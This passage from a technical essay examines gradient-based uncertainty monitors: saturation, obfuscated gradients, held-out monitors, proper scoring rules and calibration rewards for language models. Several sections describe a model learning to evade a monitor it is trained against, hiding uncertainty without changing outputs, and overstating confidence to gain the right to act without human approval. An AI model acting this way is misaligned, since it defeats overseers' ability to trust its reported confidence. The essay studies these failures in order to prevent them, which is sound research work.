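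In the two-class classifier, suppose the input and the weight are both 1, giving a logit of 1. If the noise on the weight has a standard deviation of 0.6, the gradient-based estimate of the probability's standard deviation is 0.12, and the measured value is about the same. Raising the weight to 5 saturates the output. With the noise scaled up in proportion, to a standard deviation of 3, the estimate falls to 0.02, but the measured value rises to about 0.17. The estimate is too low because it uses only the slope at a weight of 5, where the curve is nearly flat, while a drop of one standard deviation takes the weight to 2 and the probability from 0.99 to 0.88.

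The result depends on how much noise the developer adds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted spread is 0.003 and the measured spread is 0.004, so the developer would not notice the saturation. The right amount of noise is hard to choose because it represents how much the training data left undetermined. The gap between 0.02 and 0.17 shows that the gradient is misleading over that distance, but a classifier with good evidence for a confidence of 0.993 could also produce it, so the confidence may still be justified.

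Scaling the noise to the size of each weight also exposes the transfer of scale between layers. When the network f = w₂ × w₁ × x outputs 3, adding 10% noise to each weight gives the output a standard deviation of 0.43, however the scale is divided between the weights. If the noise had the same absolute size in every weight, the standard deviation would depend on that division, as the squared gradient norm does.

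If the noise is equal and independent for every weight, the comparison tests only the score's straight-line approximation, not its isotropy assumption, which can be the larger source of error. On a nonlinear regression problem, Grünefeld and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their score and the reference measurement of uncertainty. Replacing the isotropy assumption with an estimate based on the curvature of the loss, while keeping the straight-line approximation, raised the correlation to 0.97.

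*DRIFT* (2025) describes a similar test for input gradients. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts with the slope measured between two nearby points, in ten random directions per image. The mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the paper concludes that the gradients were informative. But the steps were no longer than 0.01, and a saturated classifier would also pass the test because its gradient is accurate very close to the input.

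### Taking a score apart

The GradNorm score multiplies the total size of the features (U) by the concentration of the output (V). In the unused-feature example, U rises from 3 to 15 while V stays at 0.5, so a developer who records both can see that the higher score did not come from a more confident output.

The developer could also count only features that the output layer uses, by multiplying each feature by the difference between its largest and smallest outgoing weights. This difference is zero for the unused feature, so it drops out. The correction could fail if two features cancel each other out. If both have a value of 12 and their outgoing weights are equal and opposite, together they add nothing to any logit, but each still counts in full.

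Other scores also split into factors. In the two-class classifier, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. Saturation reduces p(1 − p) from 0.197 to 0.0066 and leaves the logit's gradient at 1, so the whole fall in the score comes from higher expressed confidence. For EPGS, the factors are the gradient's length and its instability under noise. A low score that comes only from a short gradient would be worth investigating.

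Separating the factors shows where a change came from but not whether it was justified, because V rises in the same way whether a classifier learns the right answer or becomes certain of a wrong one.

### Comparing layers, losses and paths

The same change in the weights can affect gradient measurements differently. When the two-weight network goes from weights of 3 and 1 to equal weights, its squared gradients go from 1 and 9 to 3 and 3. Their total falls from 10 to 6, but their product stays at 9. Saturation would lower both the total and the product, so a lower total with an unchanged product suggests that scale has moved between layers. This test works when whole layers are rescaled, but rescaling individual neurons can change the product.

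Changing the loss can reveal saturation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The networks had no adversarial defences, yet some of their input gradients were exactly zero. One network, trained only on clear marks and empty bubbles, had a zero gradient for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

Rounding caused the zero gradients. For one image, the two logits were about 49.2 and −48.6. The exponential of the second is so much smaller than that of the first that the computer rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The probabilities then matched the label exactly, so every gradient was zero. A squared-norm monitor that used the network's own answer as the label would have reported no uncertainty. The paper counted zero gradients only for correctly classified images, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers would have looked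 equally certain.

The researchers then replaced the ordinary loss with the difference between the two logits, which does not saturate. Accuracy under the largest attacks fell from 64% to 0% for a network of the same type trained on a mix of clear and marginal marks. The ordinary loss had made the network look harder to fool than it was. But the one-weight classifier showed that a gradient that avoids saturation still doesn't reveal whether confidence is justified.

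Path-based gradients add up the effects of many small changes. In the saturated classifier, the gradient of the probability is 0.007 at a weight of 5 but averages 0.038 along the path from 5 to 2. The same approach helped integrated gradients resist a misleading facade. It reveals a flat region only if the path extends beyond that region.

Disagreement between these measurements is normal in ordinary models. EPGS, for example, was near chance on one layer and useful on another. The developer therefore has to record how much the measurements disagree before training and check whether training changes that.

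### Monitors kept out of training

Suppose two monitors check the same 1,000 answers. The first flags 300 as uncertain and the second flags 280, and a developer then trains the model only against the first. If the first monitor's count falls to 50 and the second's stays at 280, the model has probably learned to evade the first monitor without becoming much less uncertain. If both counts fall to 50, the model may have learned the answers, or its evasion may have carried over to the second monitor, as McGuinness and colleagues found with other kinds of monitor.

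The held-out monitor should have different weaknesses from the one used in training. Pairing GradNorm with the squared gradient norm works poorly for detecting overconfidence, because overconfidence improves both scores. The pair is better at detecting gradients that vanish for other reasons, because these improve the squared-norm score but worsen the GradNorm score.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured how closely two detectors of adversarial images were related. For each image, it compared the direction that would lower one detector's score with the direction that would lower the other's. On ordinary images the median cosine similarity was 0.02, so a small change that lowered one score would typically do little to the other. But for the middle half of the images the similarity ranged from −0.10 to 0.14, while for random directions among an image's 3,072 values it would almost always be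 within 0.06 of zero. So despite the low median, the detectors weren't independent on every image, and a small change that lowered one score would lower the other on some images and raise it on others. These results are for changes to the input of a fixed network, and the relationship could be different for changes to its weights.

A reserved monitor also becomes less reliable each time its result influences a decision. If a developer trains ten equally good models and keeps the one with the best reserved score, random variation alone will make that score about 1.5 standard deviations better than average.

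### Five warning signs of masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a paper on adversarial examples, lists five warning signs of misleading gradients. The last column of the table adapts each sign to changes in the weights. These adaptations are extrapolations and have not been tested.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Possible version for weights |
|---|---|---|
| One large step fools the network more often than many small ones | An attack that keeps updating its gradient should do at least as well | One large step along the gradient changes more answers than many small ones |
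| Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with full access | Full access includes everything the weaker attacker has | Gradients from a similar model change more answers than the model's own |
| Attacks with no size limit sometimes fail | An unlimited attack can turn any image into any other | Gradient steps of unlimited size fail to change some answers |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none | A useful gradient should beat chance | Random changes alter the output more than equally large changes along the gradient |
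| A larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate | The attacker can still use every smaller change | Larger permitted changes to the weights don't alter more answers |

The ballot classifiers showed the last sign clearly. Attacks on one network that used the ordinary loss succeeded every time with changes of up to 64 brightness levels, but only about 55% of the time with changes of up to 255. Attacks that used the difference between logits succeeded every time at both limits.

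The second sign appears in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers trained with a reward for correct answers. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network trained in the usual way. But its accuracy was only 8% on attack images made with the ordinary network's gradients. During PGD, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was about 0.8 in the ordinary network and −0.2 in the reward-trained one.

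This result is notable for reward-only pressure because the gradients became less useful even though the reward contained no monitor. The reward may not be the only cause, since the reward-trained network also had 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other. The measurements were of input gradients, so they don't show what happened to the parameter gradients.

A network can show none of the five signs and still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and showed none of the signs in its designers' tests. In one ImageNet experiment, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, below the 65.4% of the network without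 noise. The same happened under averaged PGD in all 16 versions they tested. They recommend adding gradient averaging to the checklist, but warn that this may still not cover every case.

Some researchers still treat the list as conclusive. *MPD-SGR* (2025) checks its defence against the five signs and reports finding no obfuscation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is more cautious. Its defence kept 81.8% accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 76.6% under a gradient-based one, which is the expected order, but the paper warns that stronger attacks might lower its accuracy further.

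*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automated this kind of checking with six indicators. One checks for gradients that are zero or that cause an error. Another samples 100 points very close to the input and checks for large changes in the loss. The others concern the attack itself, such as whether it stopped too early. For a network trained with defensive distillation, the indicators detected unusable gradients. Switching the attack from probabilities to logits then reduced the network's accuracy from 95% to 1%.

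None of the indicators flagged a problem in two networks that earlier researchers had evaluated correctly. Pintor and colleagues stress that such a result does not prove robustness, just as passing software tests does not prove that a program has no bugs. The first two indicators would be easy to adapt to a confidence monitor. But the five signs and these indicators mainly test whether gradients help an attacker change an output, so an overconfident model with accurate gradients can pass most of them.

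### Measuring the degree of masking

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes several graded measures instead of a yes-or-no test. One of the two that worked best is the cosine similarity between the changes that a single-step attack and a multi-step attack make to an image. The other is how much the direction of PGD's changes varies from step to step. The table gives the first measure for several CIFAR-10 networks, along with their accuracy under FGSM and AutoAttack.

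| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PGD | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| Trained with FGSM, after collapse | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Undefended, 20 epochs | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.29 |
| Undefended, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |

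Among the defended networks, the measure falls as the gap between the two accuracies grows. But the undefended network trained for 100 epochs scores as low as the collapsed one. The two undefended networks have the same architecture, which suggests that longer ordinary training can also make gradients less useful. A low value therefore doesn't show that a defence, or pressure from a monitor, was the cause. To check that, a developer would need a comparison model with the same amount of training and no monitor.

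Unstable gradients can also accompany real robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks to classify pictures of clothing, using larger attacks for the second. At the first step of an attack, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 in the first network and 0.20 in the second. Yet the second network was slightly more accurate under attacks of the size used for these measurements (75% against 73%), and much more accurate under larger ones (68% against 8%). Judging robustness by gradient similarity would have wrongly ranked the second network as much worse.

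### When there are no labels and no unused checks

If nobody can answer the questions and the model has already been trained against every available check, a developer can learn very little from agreement among the checks about whether the model's confidence is real.

Suppose that real learning and hidden uncertainty are equally likely explanations for a model's better score. Each of three independent checks has a 95% chance of passing a model that has really learned and a 20% chance of passing one that is hiding its uncertainty. If the model passes all three, the chance that it has really learned rises from 50% to about 99%. But if training against the checks has raised the 20% to 90%, three passes raise the chance of real learning only to 54%. If the checks also share the same weakness and always pass or fail together, they count as one check, and the chance is 51%.

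More checks of the same kind would help little, because the model could have learned to pass those too. The developer needs either some answers that people can verify or a measurement that has had no influence on the model.

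## Can uncertainty be used in training without rewarding concealment?

A developer with verified answers can use them in training as well as in testing. The developer can penalise a model for stating a confidence that doesn't match how often it is right, rather than for being unsure. A model whose honest estimate is a 60% chance of being right then gains nothing by reporting 90%. A penalty on uncertainty itself would always lower the model's score for honestly reporting that it is unsure.

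Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model only for low entropy. After a few updates, it produced the same character for every prompt, so its output was completely certain but useless.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a forecast against what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Forecasting tournaments use such rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

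Suppose a model's answer is right with probability q and the model states a confidence of r. Its Brier loss is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on r, and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q, so the honest report is the unique best one.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for being uncertain, λ × r(1 − r), which is largest at r = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For λ below 1, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

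r = (q − λ/2) / (1 − λ),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. The table shows the result for q = 0.6.

| λ | Best stated confidence | Total loss if honest | Total loss at the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.432 | 0.400 |

Overstating confidence is the best policy here, even though no gradient has been masked. The formula also implies that r − 0.5 = (q − 0.5) / (1 − λ), so the penalty moves reports away from 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the distance doubles. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is then reported at 0.1, and every answer with at least a 75% chance is reported at 1.0, so a user can no longer tell a 75% answer from a 99% one.

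Other rewards for sounding confident have a similar effect. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies models that may act without human approval if their stated confidence is high enough. If the threshold is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6, overstating confidence to reach the threshold adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the expected Brier loss, so the model benefits whenever acting alone is worth more than 0.04 to it. By the paper's formula, about 150 checked answers are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.2 with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss, but an overstatement of 0.02 would take about 15,000.

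### Calibration rewards for language models

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a seven-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss of its stated confidence. A calibrated model with a probability p of being right receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. They trained the model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

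In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a logarithmic rule, which gives a confidence of r a reward of log r if the answer is right and log(1 − r) if it is wrong. The model wrote its answer first, and training then treated that answer as fixed and scored only the confidence.

In the table, Damani and colleagues compare their model with one trained only for correct answers, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare theirs with the original model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

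| Test | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, comparison | Calibration error, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani: HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani: six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani: mathematics, trained separately | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Bani-Harouni: TriviaQA | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
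| Bani-Harouni: MedQA, not trained on | 50.7% | 51.6% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Bani-Harouni: CommonsenseQA, not trained on | 68.6% | 71.6% | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Calibration improved greatly on the kind of question used in training and less reliably on other kinds. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of the stated confidence also rose, from 0.59 to 0.86. This matches Grad Detect's best result on the same question set, although the models and the marking differed. A developer may therefore be able to get a useful confidence signal from training without using a gradient monitor.

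Rewarding calibration along with correctness can reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied Damani and colleagues' reward to an eight-billion-parameter model, it scored 32.8% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 40.0% after training for correctness alone. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy fell by an average of only about one percentage point. Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the updates that improve an overconfident model's accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. To avoid this conflict, they rewarded the answer's tokens only for correctness and the tokens stating the model's confidence only for calibration. This gave 41.6% on AIME24, with a calibration error of 0.19 instead of 0.52.

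The weight on calibration also matters, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed. If the Brier loss counts twice as much as correctness, a calibrated model with probability p of being correct earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, the calibrated model earns −0.12.

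A three-billion-parameter model behaved this way on a HotpotQA variant with missing paragraphs. With the doubled weight, its accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a correctness reward. On one mathematics dataset the doubled weight did almost no harm, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Rewarding calibration alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero everywhere. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated and hides nothing but makes the model useless.

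### What a scoring rule does to internal signals

A proper scoring rule scores whichever number the developer chooses. If that number is the model's stated confidence, the rule removes the incentive to misstate it but gives the model no incentive to change or preserve its gradients. When the two-weight network's squared gradient norm fell from 10 to 6, its output stayed the same, so its Brier loss would not have changed.

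The incentive to hide therefore depends on whether training also penalizes the monitor's score. Suppose the model is trained to minimize the Brier loss plus a penalty on that score. Overstating its confidence then raises the expected Brier loss, but lowering the score without changing any output reduces the penalty and leaves the Brier loss unchanged. Adding a calibration reward to a monitor penalty could push a model away from overconfidence and towards strict hiding, which is harder to notice.

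Even without such a penalty, the stated confidence and the monitor's score may disagree, because they measure different things. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness assigned far too high a probability to the tokens in its answers, with a calibration error of 0.36, apparently because it had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. A model could honestly state 60% confidence after such an answer even though its output was saturated, and the squared gradient norm would then indicate high confidence.

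Studies of internal activations also suggest that a model's stated confidence does not fully report its internal confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes of a model's hidden states could produce better-calibrated confidence estimates than the model stated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a calibrated measure of confidence, each partly independently of the other.

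Calibration training seems to have little effect on these internals. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward algebraically identical to Damani and colleagues' and reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. Nearly all of the change in the model's output probabilities was at the digit giving its stated confidence. A measure of similarity between the model's activations before and after training stayed close to its maximum of 1 in every layer. But that measure ignores uniform changes of scale, which can alter gradients, and Guo and Gu's team did not measure gradients.

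A developer could instead apply the scoring rule to a signal closer to the monitor. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among listed options and earns 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that choice. A right answer given a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong one earns -0.9. On average, this reward moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers their Brier loss. In one comparison, the method had a calibration error of 0.129, against 0.149 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy. The reward discourages saturation on questions with known answers, but it can't prevent strict hiding because it depends only on the outputs.

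The remaining step would be to penalize the model when the monitor's score is inaccurate. The developer would convert the score into a probability m that the answer is right, and set the penalty at (m − 1)² for a right answer and m² for a wrong one. If the chance q of a right answer is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 when m is 0.6 and 0.36 when m is 0.95, so the model no longer benefits from looking too confident. No published experiment appears to have tried this with a gradient-based monitor. The method would need labels for which answers are right, and it could make the monitor merely repeat the model's stated confidence. Both would then be wrong if the model misjudged its chances on unfamiliar questions.

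### Other options and their costs

**Using the monitor only for evaluation** means that training doesn't reward the model for a better monitor score. The drawback is that the monitor then catches errors without preventing them, and people or slower systems have to deal with every answer it flags. The developer also has to avoid retraining the model just to make the flags disappear.

Developers can **use the monitor to choose which questions to label**, so that the model is taught where it appears uncertain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes similar methods, which use entropy to weight prompts or select tokens but keep correctness as the reward. A model gains nothing by looking confident under such a scheme, but the errors that remain are increasingly ones the monitor misses. Suppose a model makes 200 errors and the monitor flags 150 of them. If labelling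 and training correct all 150, the monitor catches none of the remaining 50, although the model has hidden nothing. Labelling a random sample of unflagged questions would reveal this problem, but many of those labels would go to questions the model already gets right.

**Rewarding abstention** lets an unsure model be honest instead of guessing. Tan and colleagues described a rule by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 on average by answering. With t = 0.5, it would gain 0.2. The developer has to choose one t for all users, and an abstention doesn't show whether the model's chance of being right was 70% or 7%. Averaging the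 rule over many thresholds solves both problems, and Tan and colleagues proved that this always produces a scoring rule under which honesty and effort are optimal. With suitable weights, the average equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

A softer version lets the model answer but flag its doubt. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Unlike the stated confidence, the marker changed the model's later layers considerably, so a monitor that reads those layers might need refitting.

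**Staying close to the original model** limits how far any flawed reward can take it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that methods with no reference model broke down once the model had moved too far from its starting point. Rewarding low entropy gave stable results with a one-billion-parameter model, but no setting tested gave stable improvement at 2.8 billion. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed further during correctness-only training were also worse calibrated. But staying close can't prevent strict hiding, and a strong pull towards the original also preserves its faults. The model Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from, for example, had a calibration error of 0.35. Damani and colleagues got their improvements with no such pull.

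### Should developers train on monitors at all?

The main argument for using uncertainty in training is that nobody can label every answer a model gives, and the model's internal signals contain information that its words leave out. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses this information without rewarding confidence as such, by training a model to state the confidence that a probe reads from its hidden states. If the developer computes those targets before training, the model can't improve its result by changing what the probe reads. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) also turns estimates from internal representations into training feedback.

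These signals need to be accurate from the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists two conditions for rewarding low entropy: the original model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of training on self-assessed rewards. In the runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

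Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique" because it may destroy the developer's ability to see what the model is doing. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues against treating research on the technique as off limits. The post leaves open whether using such methods in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but argues that only research can settle this. It also describes the immediate risk as small, since the methods would be very awkward to add to the way developers currently train those models.

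*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* offers the human brain as a precedent for this kind of training. People feel good when they merely believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to the belief itself. But the post agrees with critics of the straightforward version for language models. The precedent is also weak support for confidence monitors, because people often persuade themselves of what is pleasant to believe.

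Whether training on a monitor is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the monitor loses. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers and the monitor catches 60% of them, so 120 reach users unflagged. If training on the monitor removes 10% of the errors, 270 remain, and the monitor must catch at least 56% of them to keep users from being worse off. If it now catches only 40%, 162 wrong answers reach users unflagged, even though the model makes fewer errors. The monitors that Prasad and colleagues used to reduce false claims seem to have stayed accurate enough, but that set-up included a frozen copy and a reward for retractions. A plain penalty on a gradient score has neither safeguard. A developer who has labels can reward calibration directly and keep the monitor as a check. Without labels, the case for training on the monitor is stronger, but the developer has no direct way to measure how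 many errors the monitor still catches.
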